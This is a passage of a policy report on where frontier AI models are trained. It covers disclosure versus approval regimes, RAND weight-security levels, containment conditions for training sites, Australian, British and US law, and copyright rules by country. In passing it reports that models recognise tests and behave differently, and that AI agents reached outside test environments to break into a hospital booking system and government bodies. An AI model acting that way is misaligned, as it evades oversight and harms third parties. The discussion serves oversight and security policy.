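*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, supports the disclosure requirements in California's law. It argues that governments know too little about AI risks to write good rules and a bad rule could last for years, but waiting leaves the public exposed. It says such disclosure gives lawmakers better evidence for later laws and lets each developer change its methods as the technology changes. The report accepts that California will need more capacity for evaluation and must make sure it is told about serious incidents.

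Critics reply that developers are assessing themselves. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, argues that the heaviest duties in the AI Act depend on what developers declare about themselves. It asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Publication also helps only if readers can act on what they learn. A customer can switch to another model, but a hospital attacked by a rogue agent can't protect itself that way because it never chose the developer.

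The weakness of current tests is the best argument against requiring approval. Testers can find a dangerous ability in a model but can't rule one out, because a better prompt or tool might reveal it. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently. Before training, there is no finished model to test, so a regulator has to rely on forecasts.

In a hypothetical example, developers propose 100 training runs, five of which would produce a model that causes a catastrophe. The regulator correctly flags four of the five but also flags one in ten of the safe runs. It therefore blocks four dangerous runs and about ten safe ones, and approves the fifth dangerous run. If each block leaves 100,000 chips idle for a month at US$2 an hour per chip, blocking the safe runs costs about US$1.4 billion. The four catastrophes prevented would have cost at least US$4 billion under the American bill's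 definition, so blocking is worth it in this example.

If only one run in 100 is dangerous, the same forecast prevents an expected US$0.8 billion of harm, while the mistakes still cost about US$1.4 billion. The policy then costs more than it saves, even though the forecast is just as accurate. It would be worthwhile again if the potential catastrophe were much larger. People who disagree about approval are often disagreeing about the share of runs that are dangerous and the size of the worst outcome, and nobody can yet measure either.

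A lack of qualified evaluators makes both disclosure laws and permits harder to enforce. The EU's 36 staff have to cover every leading developer. Under the American bill, the largest developers don't have to hire a verifier until a year after the government licenses one with room for new clients, and the bill requires yearly reports on whether there are enough verifiers. The British committee hopes that AI assurance could become an export industry for the UK. A shortage is a bigger problem under a permit system because it stops the training run, rather than just delaying an audit as it would under a disclosure law.

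Supporters of approval have a good reply to both problems: a training standard doesn't have to depend on predicting what the model can do. The summer break-ins began with test environments that let a model reach outside systems. Without knowing how capable the model will be, an inspector can check whether the machines have a route to the internet, whether someone watches the model's actions, and whether staff can halt the run. These checks need network and security engineers, who are much easier to find than specialists in biological weapons tests. Developers will object that models learn useful skills from working online, but they could apply for monitored access to particular sites.

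The law could therefore block training that lacks basic containment and security, and rely on externally verified disclosures to judge a model's capabilities. Once there is a finished model to test, regulators would need the power to delay its release, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights. The AI Act covers much of the release stage but gives regulators no clear power over training. None of Australia's six announced duties includes a power to stop a training run.

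If a host country adopted such a power, a developer considering a site there would want to know how long a halt could last. Under the American bill's procedure, a provisional order could idle the imaginary run for 45 days, which would cost about US$216 million in chip time at the same price. A company can budget for that sum but not for final orders, because the government could renew them every 90 days for as long as it found the danger imminent.

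## Security of models and data centres

Security conditions protect a model and its site from outsiders and insiders, while safety conditions limit the harm the model itself can do. A site can meet either set of conditions without meeting the other.

Suppose a training site in Queensland has high fences, vetted staff and weights that no single employee can copy. During a test, the developer gives the model an ordinary internet connection, and the model breaks into a hospital's booking system to finish its task. This is a failure of safety rather than security, because nobody has stolen or altered anything at the site. The Medicare portal breach was probably a failure of this kind, and *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) mentions reports of similar attacks by AI agents on government bodies in the United States and Canada. Now suppose the developer disconnects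 its test machines from the internet and trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a contractor sells a copy of the weights. Although the model passed its safety tests, this security failure lets the buyer cheaply retrain it to stop refusing.

Some measures, such as allowing a data centre very few outgoing connections, both make theft harder and leave a misbehaving model fewer ways to escape.

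### Five levels of protection

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, introduced the best-known scale of security for model weights. Each of its five levels (SL1 to SL5) is defined by the kind of attacker that a developer should be able to resist.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to resist | Attacker's rough resources |
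|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to US$1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to US$10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to US$1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to US$10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to US$1 billion |

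RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* treats weights as the main target because a single file holds the results of the developer's spending on data, research and computing. According to the report, a thief gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights in its summary of the same name.

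The hypothetical 35-day training run on 100,000 chips would cost about US$168 million in chip time at US$2 per chip-hour, before salaries and failed experiments. An attacker with the US$10 million budget in the SL4 row would pay about 6% of that for the same weights. A state could easily justify that expense, so SL3 is too low a target for a country that hosts frontier training, though it might be a reasonable starting point for smaller models.

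SL5 is much harder to reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn the level into requirements for AI data centres, cautiously defines it as protection that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers. A private company can't easily design defences against tools that only intelligence agencies know about. If Australia required SL5, the Australian Signals Directorate would have to share what it knows with the developer and probably help to inspect the site.

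The levels are also awkward to write into law. No inspector can prove that a site would survive a year-long attack by a hundred state hackers. A list of required measures is easy to check but soon goes out of date. A regulator could combine the two by setting minimum measures and then hiring a team to attack the site with roughly the resources in the table. A later RAND report on how governments enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors concludes that a working regime needs capable institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance and means of enforcement. Australia has announced a regulator and a duty to maintain security controls, but has not said who would check those controls.

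### Conditions for the site

A training site has no customers to serve, so it can limit its outgoing traffic much more tightly than an inference site can. The trillion-weight model described earlier takes up two terabytes. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it abroad in about 27 minutes, but if the whole site's outgoing traffic were limited to 10 megabits per second, the theft would take more than 18 days, which would give guards time to notice. The limit would not work at an inference site that gives a billion answers a day, because at about 1,000 tokens an answer and four bytes a token, the answers alone come to four terabytes a day, twice the size of the model.

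The developer would still have to move the finished weights out of the training site. A host could require approval from two senior employees for each transfer, encryption throughout, and a record of where every copy goes. A slow connection also rules out splitting a training run between distant sites, unless the link between them has its own protection.

Limits at the data centre do little to protect model weights if copies exist elsewhere. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still store weights on their own hardware and laptops, though developers will probably move them entirely into data centres. The law could forbid such copies, but the Australian regulator would find it hard to check researchers' laptops in San Francisco.

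Staff vetting has a similar limit. Australia can require background checks on the technicians who enter the building, but many of the people with the most access will be engineers who log in from California. Australia could require equivalent checks for remote staff, accept their American security clearances, or allow certain actions only from inside the site. The last option is the most secure but also the most inconvenient for a developer, whose best engineers may be unwilling to travel to Queensland to fix a failed run.

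Supply-chain checks look for equipment that someone altered before delivery. A frontier site may use chips made in Taiwan, servers assembled in a third country and control software from a dozen suppliers. Nobody can take apart 100,000 chips, but inspectors can examine a random sample. The operator can also refuse any software that lacks the maker's digital signature. Power and cooling equipment needs the same care, since an attacker who can switch off the cooling pumps can stop a training run.

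The developer's research methods are harder to protect than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of it. A site staffed only by technicians would hold few of these secrets. But Australia also wants training companies to invest in local research and skills, and each researcher they hire in Brisbane to meet that condition is another person who could reveal something. The investment is probably worth that risk, but the developer may respond by keeping its most sensitive work in its home country.

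### What Australian law already covers

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 generally covers a commercial data centre only if it serves a government or holds important data for the operator of another critical asset, such as a bank, hospital or power company. Important data includes personal information on 20,000 people. This legal category is narrower than PM&C's description of data centres as "critical infrastructure for the modern economy".

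A site that Zerra DC leased entirely to Anthropic for training would have neither kind of customer, so the Act might not cover it. An inference site could come under the Act once banks and agencies used it for important data. The minister can declare further assets critical, but only on certain national security or economic grounds. Adding large training sites to the definition would be simpler, and Britain is doing this for data centres in general. As introduced, the bill before the British parliament covers commercial data centres with an electrical capacity of at least 1 megawatt, and those that serve only their owner from 10 megawatts.

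If an Australian site qualifies, its operator must run a risk programme that covers cyber attacks, staff, suppliers and physical hazards. The Act also lets the government direct the operator and, as a last resort, have the Signals Directorate intervene during a serious cyber incident.

| Condition | Existing law, if the site qualifies | Gap for frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Graded protection of weights | A general cyber security standard | No level of protection for weights |
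| Staff vetting | Suitability checks on critical workers | Developer's engineers who log in from abroad |
| Supply-chain checks | A plan to reduce risks from suppliers | No required inspection of AI chips |
| Breach reports | 12 or 72 hours, depending on the effect | Thefts from the developer's foreign sites |
| Physical and network protection | Part of the risk programme | No limit on outgoing data |

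The cyber standard is low for protecting model weights. The rules made under the Act in 2023 let an operator choose among several frameworks, including the first maturity level of the government's Essential Eight, which is designed to stop attackers who use widely available tools. That is closer to SL1 or SL2 than to SL4. The reporting deadlines also suit power cuts better than theft. Operators have 12 hours to report an incident that seriously disrupts the service, but they would have 72 hours to report a theft of weights, because quietly copying them doesn't disrupt the service.

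Separately, under the Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975, a foreign investor usually needs the Treasurer's approval to start or buy into a "national security business" of any value. That category includes companies responsible for critical infrastructure, so the gap in the first Act carries over into this one. Other tests can apply, such as those for large acquisitions and long leases of land, and the Treasurer can call in some deals for review if they raise national security concerns.

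The Treasurer can approve an investment on condition that, for instance, only cleared staff enter certain rooms or an independent auditor reports each year. This power is flexible for a single site, but the public may never see the conditions. It also applies only to investments. A developer that rents chips by the hour from an Australian data centre acquires no land or company, so the Treasurer may have nothing to review even if the developer trains a frontier model there.

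### Britain's attempt to reach developers abroad

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update Britain's rules on the computer systems behind essential services. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the bill would extend direct regulation to data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and "critical suppliers" that regulators designate. The House of Commons passed the bill on 16 June 2026 and the House of Lords examined it in committee in early September, according to UK Parliament's record.

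The government then decided to use the bill for AI. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised to explore how to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight, and how near misses could be reported. The government tabled a new clause a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as understanding how AI incidents happen and preventing a repeat, and says secondary legislation (rules that ministers make under an act) and consultation with industry will settle the details.

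Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much broader power. According to Smith, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. But in Smith's example, the bill covers the developer as a critical supplier because an energy company or data centre in Britain uses its model. The power therefore depends on use by a regulated British service, and would not cover an American developer whose model no such service used.

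The same example shows how hard the power could be to use. A British utility might build its fault detector on weights published by a Chinese company. The Chinese company may not know the utility exists and could ignore a request to inspect its offices. Britain would have more success dealing with a developer that has British staff and revenue, or telling the utility to stop using the model. The clause would also do little about training, because a developer has not yet supplied anyone with a model that is still in training.

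Smith objects that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage, so the debate due on Monday 26 October is probably the only real chance to scrutinise it. The complaint is fair, because ministers would settle the details of the power later. The clause has no force until both houses agree to it and the bill becomes law, and most of it would take effect later still. NCC Group, a cyber security company, expects the new rules to be fully in force by 2028–29, after consultation and secondary legislation, which parliament examines less closely than a bill.

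The other objection is that inspections could make developers slower to offer their models in Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Since Britain reached 7% without a frontier AI law, other causes must explain much of the delay. EU regulation could explain the four-point difference, but so could privacy law or the work of translating products.

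British politicians have also discussed switching AI off. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed letting ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. Members of the House of Lords wanted an emergency "kill switch", but *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the reply that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. A power to shut down models in British data centres would not let ministers order an American company to keep one running. According to Valerie Vaz MP, MPs voted by 255 to 77 in June against requiring the government to publish a strategy on reliance on foreign technology.

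### When the home government decides

A host country may have the data centre building and the power lines while another government controls the chips, the transfer of model weights and access to the finished model. The US government has this control over nearly every frontier developer outside China.

American export rules cover advanced AI chips even when they are made in Taiwan. At the start of 2026, sellers needed a licence to send the most advanced chips to China and many other countries. They did not normally need one for Australia, unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The controls also apply after export, so an Australian operator could not sell its old chips to a Chinese company without American permission.

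Weights are less strictly controlled. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would also have limited chip sales to most of the world, but not to Australia and 17 other close partners. Four months later the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. That left no general licence requirement for weights, although exporters still needed permission to support foreign weapons programmes or the military intelligence services of certain countries.

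An American developer can therefore build and train in Australia fairly freely, but US policy was reversed quickly and could be again, which is a risk for Australia. A data centre may last for decades, but its chips need replacing every few years. If the US government stopped new chip shipments, the Queensland site would keep running at first, then lose capacity as chips failed and fall behind sites with newer ones.

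Conflicts over access are more likely than a complete cut-off. If Australia required a developer to show its newest model to the Signals Directorate and the US government forbade sharing it with any foreign agency, the developer could not obey both. It would almost certainly obey the US government and accept the Australian penalty, because its directors, most of its staff and its shareholders are in the United States. A suspension order under a law like the proposed FRONTIER Act would probably require an American developer to stop using the model in Queensland too, even if Australian hospitals relied on it.

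Australia could use export controls to restrict the transfer of frontier model weights abroad. The Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 requires permits to send listed military and dual-use technology overseas, including electronically, and the government could add frontier weights to the list. But refusing to let an American company take its own model home would deter other developers from training in Australia. The government could instead ask for a copy to stay in the country under joint control, for use if the connection to the United States failed. Developers would resist because they would have another copy to protect, and the US government might also object.

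A treaty with the United States would be more reliable than a clause in Australian law. The two governments could agree that American rules permit Australian inspections, that each accepts the other's staff clearances, and that neither cuts off essential services without notice. Australia has a reasonable chance of getting these terms because it belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

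### A source of security or a target

PM&C's consultation paper describes data centre investment as "essential to our national security" and suggests that Australia, as a trusted Five Eyes member, could be the infrastructure partner for its region. For inference, the security case for running models in local data centres is fairly strong if the owner and its government keep the service on, since a local copy of a model doesn't depend on undersea cables.

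Training a frontier model at a data centre puts unreleased weights there, which foreign spies will want more than models customers can already use. Hosting the training doesn't by itself give the host country access to those weights. In a war, an enemy might also attack the site to slow American AI development, whether or not Australia used the models. Even a short cyber attack could disrupt the local power supply, since suddenly losing a two-gigawatt load can destabilise a grid.

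Australia has accepted this kind of bargain before at Pine Gap, the satellite intelligence base near Alice Springs that it runs jointly with the United States. The base has long been a likely target in a major war. In return, Australians work throughout it and share in its intelligence, and official policy is that its activities take place with the Australian government's "full knowledge and concurrence". Australia would have none of these rights at a commercial training site unless parliament or a treaty created them.

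The risk that hosting training would make Australia a target can be overstated, because an enemy that wanted to damage American AI would have many sites to choose from in the United States, and Australia already holds valuable targets. Refusing to host training would not end the country's dependence on foreign models either. The added danger seems acceptable if inspectors can examine the model and the site meets something like SL4. If the developer offers only rent and construction jobs, Australia would be guarding the weights of a very valuable foreign model without knowing what the model can do.

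## Copyright and the place where a model is trained

To train a model, a developer has to copy a vast number of other people's works, and the law of the country where a copy is made usually applies to it. Under the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, an Australian novelist has rights in nearly every country, but those rights differ by country. If a developer copies the novel in Texas, American law decides whether the novelist has a claim, whereas Australian law would decide if the copying took place in Queensland. A developer can therefore change which country's rules apply to its training data by moving its servers.

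### Which acts may infringe

Developers usually copy works into a data set, format them and process them during training and testing (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Doing this without a licence is generally illegal unless an exception applies. Developers don't have to carry out all of these steps in one country.

When a developer collects web pages, it makes the copies on the server that receives them. If that server is in Oregon, Australian law will probably not apply to copying an Australian newspaper's website. But if the developer then sends the collection to a data centre in Queensland, it makes a new copy of every work there, and Australian law applies to those copies.

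The training run also makes copies, because the chips load each passage into memory to process it. These copies are brief, and many countries have narrow exceptions for temporary copies that form part of a technical process. A developer might try to use such an exception by storing its data in Texas and streaming it to a training site in Queensland, but the exception would be a weak legal basis for a site that costs billions.

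Some training needs few works owned by others. A developer could do the main training run in Texas, then do reinforcement learning in Queensland on tasks it wrote or licensed. Australia's rules on copying would then be a much smaller obstacle than developers suggest when they talk about "training" as a whole.

Moving the finished weights can infringe copyright only if they contain copies of the works. Nobody can recover most of the training text from a model, but some models reproduce famous songs or passages almost exactly. Courts in London and Munich have reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies.

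A model's answer that reproduces a protected work may infringe copyright in the country where the user receives it. The developer faces that risk wherever it trained the model, so the risk matters little in choosing where to train.

### Broad exceptions in Japan and Singapore

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a work to the extent necessary if the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it. The article lists data analysis as an example of such a use. The exception covers commercial developers, and copyright owners can't opt out. It does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests, given the nature or purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use.

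Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs explained these limits in 2024 guidance. The exception probably does not apply if a developer copies, without paying, a database of articles sold for data analysis, because this harms the database's intended market. It also does not apply if a developer trains a model on one illustrator's pictures so that users can generate images with the same creative expression, because enjoyment is then one of the purposes. A frontier developer that trains on trillions of tokens for general use is much safer legally.

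Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for "computational data analysis", which includes using works as examples to improve a computer program. The conditions are stricter than Japan's:

- The developer must have lawful access to the work, so it can't get around a paywall.
- It may use the copy only for the analysis or to prepare for it.
- It may supply the copy to others only to verify results or for collaborative research.
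- If the source was itself an infringing copy, the developer must not have known this. If the source was a flagrantly infringing website, it must also have had no reasonable way of knowing that. A further exception covers purposes that the government prescribes.

Copyright owners can't opt out by contract, because the Act voids any term that excludes the exception. A developer can build its own data set in Singapore under section 244, but the limit on supply means a data broker can't use the section to build one and sell copies to developers.

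### The EU exception and the opt-out

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires every member state to allow copying of lawfully accessible works for text and data mining. Commercial developers can rely on this rule and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. An owner can opt out by expressly reserving the right "in an appropriate manner", which for online works means in a machine-readable form. A separate exception for scientific research by universities and similar bodies has no opt-out.

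What counts as an adequate opt-out is still disputed. The copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais expected the EU's Court of Justice to clarify this in coming cases, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025). In practice, many publishers use a robots.txt file, in which a website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away from all or part of the site. A newspaper can add this file to its own website but not to a blog that has copied one of its articles.

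*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. A Hungarian publisher sued after Google's chatbot summarised an article about a singer's plan to put dolphins in Lake Balaton, according to the law firm REVERA. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the two questions about training. He reasoned that nothing showed Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right protects (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had already urged the Court to be cautious because the facts were "murky".

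Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports Advocate General Szpunar's view that Article 4 generally permits training on protected works, as long as the developer has lawful access and avoids obvious pirate sites. But Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, warns that his remarks on hypothetical matters are sometimes "a provisional view only". Those remarks include his discussion of training outside the EU, so a later case will probably have to settle that question.

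An advocate general's opinion doesn't bind the Court, though the judges often follow it. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation. If the judges take Szpunar's advice, they will leave the main question about training unanswered, and developers with sites in Europe will have an encouraging opinion to cite but no ruling.

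### Fair use in the United States

American law has no specific exception for data mining. Under section 107 of the Copyright Act, courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: its purpose and character, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much of the work the user took; and how the use affects the market for the work.

Two federal judges in California ruled for developers in June 2025. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books was highly transformative, meaning that Anthropic used them for a very different purpose from the original. Scanning books it had bought was also fair use, but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown enough harm to their market. But the judge thought training would often be illegal if copyright owners brought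 better evidence, since a model can flood a market with competing works.

Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) gives the terms as about US$3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, with court approval in July 2026. The total of nearly US$1.5 billion is about nine times the chip cost of the imaginary 35-day training run. Anthropic would have paid less if it had bought the books, so the total is a better measure of the cost of piracy than of the cost of training. The settlement covered only books that someone had registered promptly with the US Copyright Office, which many foreign publishers don't do.

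In the first appeals court ruling, on 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a decision that the AI company Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material from Westlaw, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) describes the ruling as a rejection of fair use for copying to build training data, which is accurate for Ross, a company that was building a competitor to Westlaw. However, the court distinguished Ross's search tool from generative AI, so a developer of general-purpose models can still argue that its purpose is different.

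A larger case in New York combines claims against OpenAI by authors and newspapers. *Music industry intervenes in Open AI's big legal battle with newspapers* (Cooke, 2026) reports that the music industry has filed arguments there because its own lawsuits also depend on fair use. An appeals court's rulings bind only the federal courts in its region, so a developer with a site in Texas could get different rulings depending on where the copyright owner sues. American law is therefore less certain than Japan's. Developers accept the uncertainty partly because they already have their data, staff and machines in the country, and because the California rulings support them.

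### Permission in Australia and Britain

Australia's Copyright Act 1968 allows "fair dealing" for listed purposes such as research or study, criticism, parody and news reporting. None plainly covers copying millions of works to train a commercial model. Corrs' *Five decisions that will define Australia’s AI future* concludes that developers will generally need permission. In the July speech, Albanese said that no company should train AI on Australian works "without the artist's control" and that anything less is theft.

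The United Kingdom has a data mining exception in section 29A of its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, but only for non-commercial research by someone with lawful access to the work. Sidley's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision* points out that the UK has no equivalent of American fair use. In December 2024 the government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's, but has not enacted one.

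All the rules in the table are in force.

| Rule | Commercial training | Can the owner opt out? | Access to the works | Other main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Allowed | No | No express condition | No purpose of enjoyment and no unreasonable prejudice to the owner |
| Singapore, section 244 | Allowed | No, not even by contract | Lawful, with limits on pirated sources | No other use of the copies and very little sharing |
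| EU, Article 4 | Allowed | Yes | Lawful | Copies kept only as long as the mining requires |
| US, section 107 | Depends on the four factors | No formal right | Piracy can count against the developer | Harm to the market for the work |
| UK, section 29A | Not allowed without permission | No, for non-commercial research | Lawful | Acknowledgement of the source where practical |
| Australia, fair dealing | Permission generally needed | Does not arise | No general exception | Only the listed purposes |

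Suppose a developer wants to train on a public website whose owner has posted a machine-readable opt-out. It could do so in Japan or Singapore if it met the other conditions, and in the United States it could argue fair use. In the EU it would have to exclude the site, and in Australia it would need permission even without the opt-out.

### When a developer brings in a model trained abroad

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the British company Stability AI for training an image generator, Stable Diffusion, on Getty's pictures. Tobitt (2025) reported for *Press Gazette* that Getty dropped this claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Stability AI's British base didn't help Getty, because the claim depended on where the copying took place.

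Getty then relied on the rule that it is unlawful to import an "infringing copy" into the UK for business purposes. The term includes an article if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the question was whether this rule covered the weights that Stability AI made available to British users.

In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, according to Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*. Downloaded weights could therefore count as an import. Getty also needed to show that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy. She held that it was not, although Getty's pictures may have helped to make it, because the model did not store the pictures and "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of them, in the words that Sidley quotes.

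According to Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*, the immediate result is that a developer can bring a model trained abroad into the UK without committing this kind of infringement if the weights hold no copies of the work. The court did not decide whether the training would have been lawful in Britain. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that UK copyright law will not apply to companies that train outside the UK.

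The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) announced the hearing at the Court of Appeal. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" doesn't require an actual copy. If Getty wins, a developer that trained a model in Texas could be liable for importing its weights into Britain, even if the training was fair use in the United States.

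Such a win could push inference sites abroad, although Britain wants them at home for speed and security. The import rule applies only to weights that enter the country, so it would not cover a developer that keeps its weights in Ireland or Virginia and sends British customers only the answers.

### The Munich ruling

On 31 July 2026 a regional court in Munich went much further than the London court. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers, had sued the American company Suno over a music generator trained on six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno admitted that it had bypassed YouTube's copy protection to extract the songs. When GEMA typed in each song's title, lyrics and style, the model produced music that closely resembled the original.

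The court held that the model had memorised the songs, so storing the model on German servers unlawfully copied them. It compared the weights to a compressed JPEG picture or MP3 recording, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The data mining exception did not apply because it covers only the copying that analysis requires, and keeping a whole song in the weights goes beyond that.

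The Munich ruling and the *Getty* judgment differ partly because of the evidence. Smith found that the model contained no pictures, while GEMA could get recognisable songs out of a different model. SKW Schwarz reports that GEMA needed between four and 176 prompts for each song. Under the Munich court's approach, a developer could be liable for the songs its model can reproduce but not for millions of others it was trained on.

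The Munich court also ruled on Suno's training in the United States. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls it the first European decision to find that training entirely outside the EU can lead to copyright liability in Germany. The judges applied American law to the American copying and rejected fair use. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* explains that they distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because users in those cases got little or none of the training data in the outputs. The judges ordered Suno to stop copying the six songs for training, including in the United States. The penalty is up to €250,000 for each breach, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*.

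In *Court rules in favour of music creators*, GEMA welcomes the chance to enforce its members' rights "in countries including the United States". That may be optimistic. The court had power over the American training only because a German law lets collecting societies, but not publishers or record labels, bring all their claims against one infringer together. The judgment is also open to appeal, and an American court might refuse to enforce an order about copying in America. Suno would be under real pressure only if it wanted to keep doing business in Germany.

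The part of the ruling about stored weights matters more for host countries. If Australian courts followed it, the planned inference campus near Brisbane could infringe copyright in any work that Anthropic's models had memorised, even if no model was trained there. If they followed *Getty*, the campus would not infringe in this way. But the Australian import rule leaves room for argument, because its test is whether making the "article" in Australia would have infringed, and it does not use the words "infringing copy", on which Getty's case depended.

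### The EU's copyright policy duty

The EU has tried to deal with training abroad through the AI Act. Article 53 requires every developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the copyright directive. The developer must also publish a summary of its training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork but not from these two duties. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

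A recital in the Act's introduction says that the policy duty applies wherever the developer made the copies, so that nobody gains an advantage in Europe from lower copyright standards elsewhere. But recitals don't create duties, and the article only requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A developer that trained in Texas could argue that it had nothing to comply with because EU copyright law never applied to its copying.

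The Commission has good grounds for applying the duty to models trained outside the EU. Article 53 specifically mentions opt-outs, and most frontier training takes place outside the EU, so a duty limited to training inside it would apply to hardly any of the models that parliament and governments had in mind. No court has yet decided between the two readings.

The cost of training a second model also helps the Commission. Suppose European opt-outs remove 5% of a developer's text. The developer could train one model without that text and sell it everywhere, or spend about US$168 million in chip time on a second model for Europe. Most developers would probably choose the single model, in which case European opt-outs would affect training in Texas or Queensland too. This works only while the European market is worth more to the developer than the missing text.

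Checking compliance is harder. The Commission's template for the summary includes a list of the top 10% of the web domains a large developer scraped, by amount of content. That list will probably include a national newspaper's site but not a novelist's personal website. A developer may also have bought a data set from a broker that ignored opt-outs, or collected pages before their owner opted out. Developers that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice promise to follow robots.txt and exclude known piracy sites. When the code opened for signature in 2025, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

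Even if the Commission fines a developer for breaching the duty, it can't award anything to a songwriter. A copyright owner who wants compensation must still show infringement under national copyright law. The Munich court held that compliance with the AI Act does not remove copyright liability.

The EU's approach can probably make large developers respect clear opt-outs on major websites, wherever they train their models. It gives copyright owners some control over future copying, but it doesn't by itself get them paid for past or future training.

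### The problem for a host country

The case of Dogworld, a Canberra band whose songs someone scraped for training, shows why the choice is hard for Australia. If parliament keeps the present law and the developer trains in Texas, the band has no Australian claim over that training. It can sue under American law, but it may lose on fair use and be paid nothing. If parliament adopts a copyright exception for training and the developer comes to Queensland, the band has no claim over the copying there either.

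Some of these outcomes are worse for the band than others. A country that keeps the right can still offer permission to train in return for payment, as the proposed permits and licences try to do, while one that has already given developers a free exception has little left to trade. But the right gives a country leverage only if a developer wants to train there.

Creators reply that parliament can change the law so that moving training abroad no longer avoids the claim. Parliament could, for example, extend the import rule to any model whose training would have infringed copyright at home, whether or not the weights hold copies. This is roughly how Getty wants the current rule to be read. To include hosted models, the rule would also have to cover companies that sell answers from servers abroad.

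Another method is to make compliance with domestic copyright law a condition of selling a model. The House of Lords voted for a similar rule in January 2025, in an amendment proposed by the film director and peer Beeban Kidron. It would have required developers with links to the UK to comply with UK copyright law wherever they trained their models, but the House of Commons removed it.

These proposals would treat foreign and domestic training alike and so remove the copyright reason to move a site. They are sound in principle, since countries already apply safety standards to imported cars without running the foreign factories. Copying is harder to check than car safety, however, because an inspector can test the car, but the owner of a song usually can't tell from a finished model whether its developer copied the song. A sales condition would need either records of the training data, with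 a penalty for hiding them, or a presumption of copying that the developer has to disprove.

The other difficulty is how to respond if a developer refuses to comply. Australia could ban the model, but that would also hurt Australian businesses and security agencies, which already use American models. A court order to pay would therefore be a more believable threat than an order to withdraw the model, at least against a developer with substantial assets in the country, such as a multibillion-dollar campus near Brisbane.

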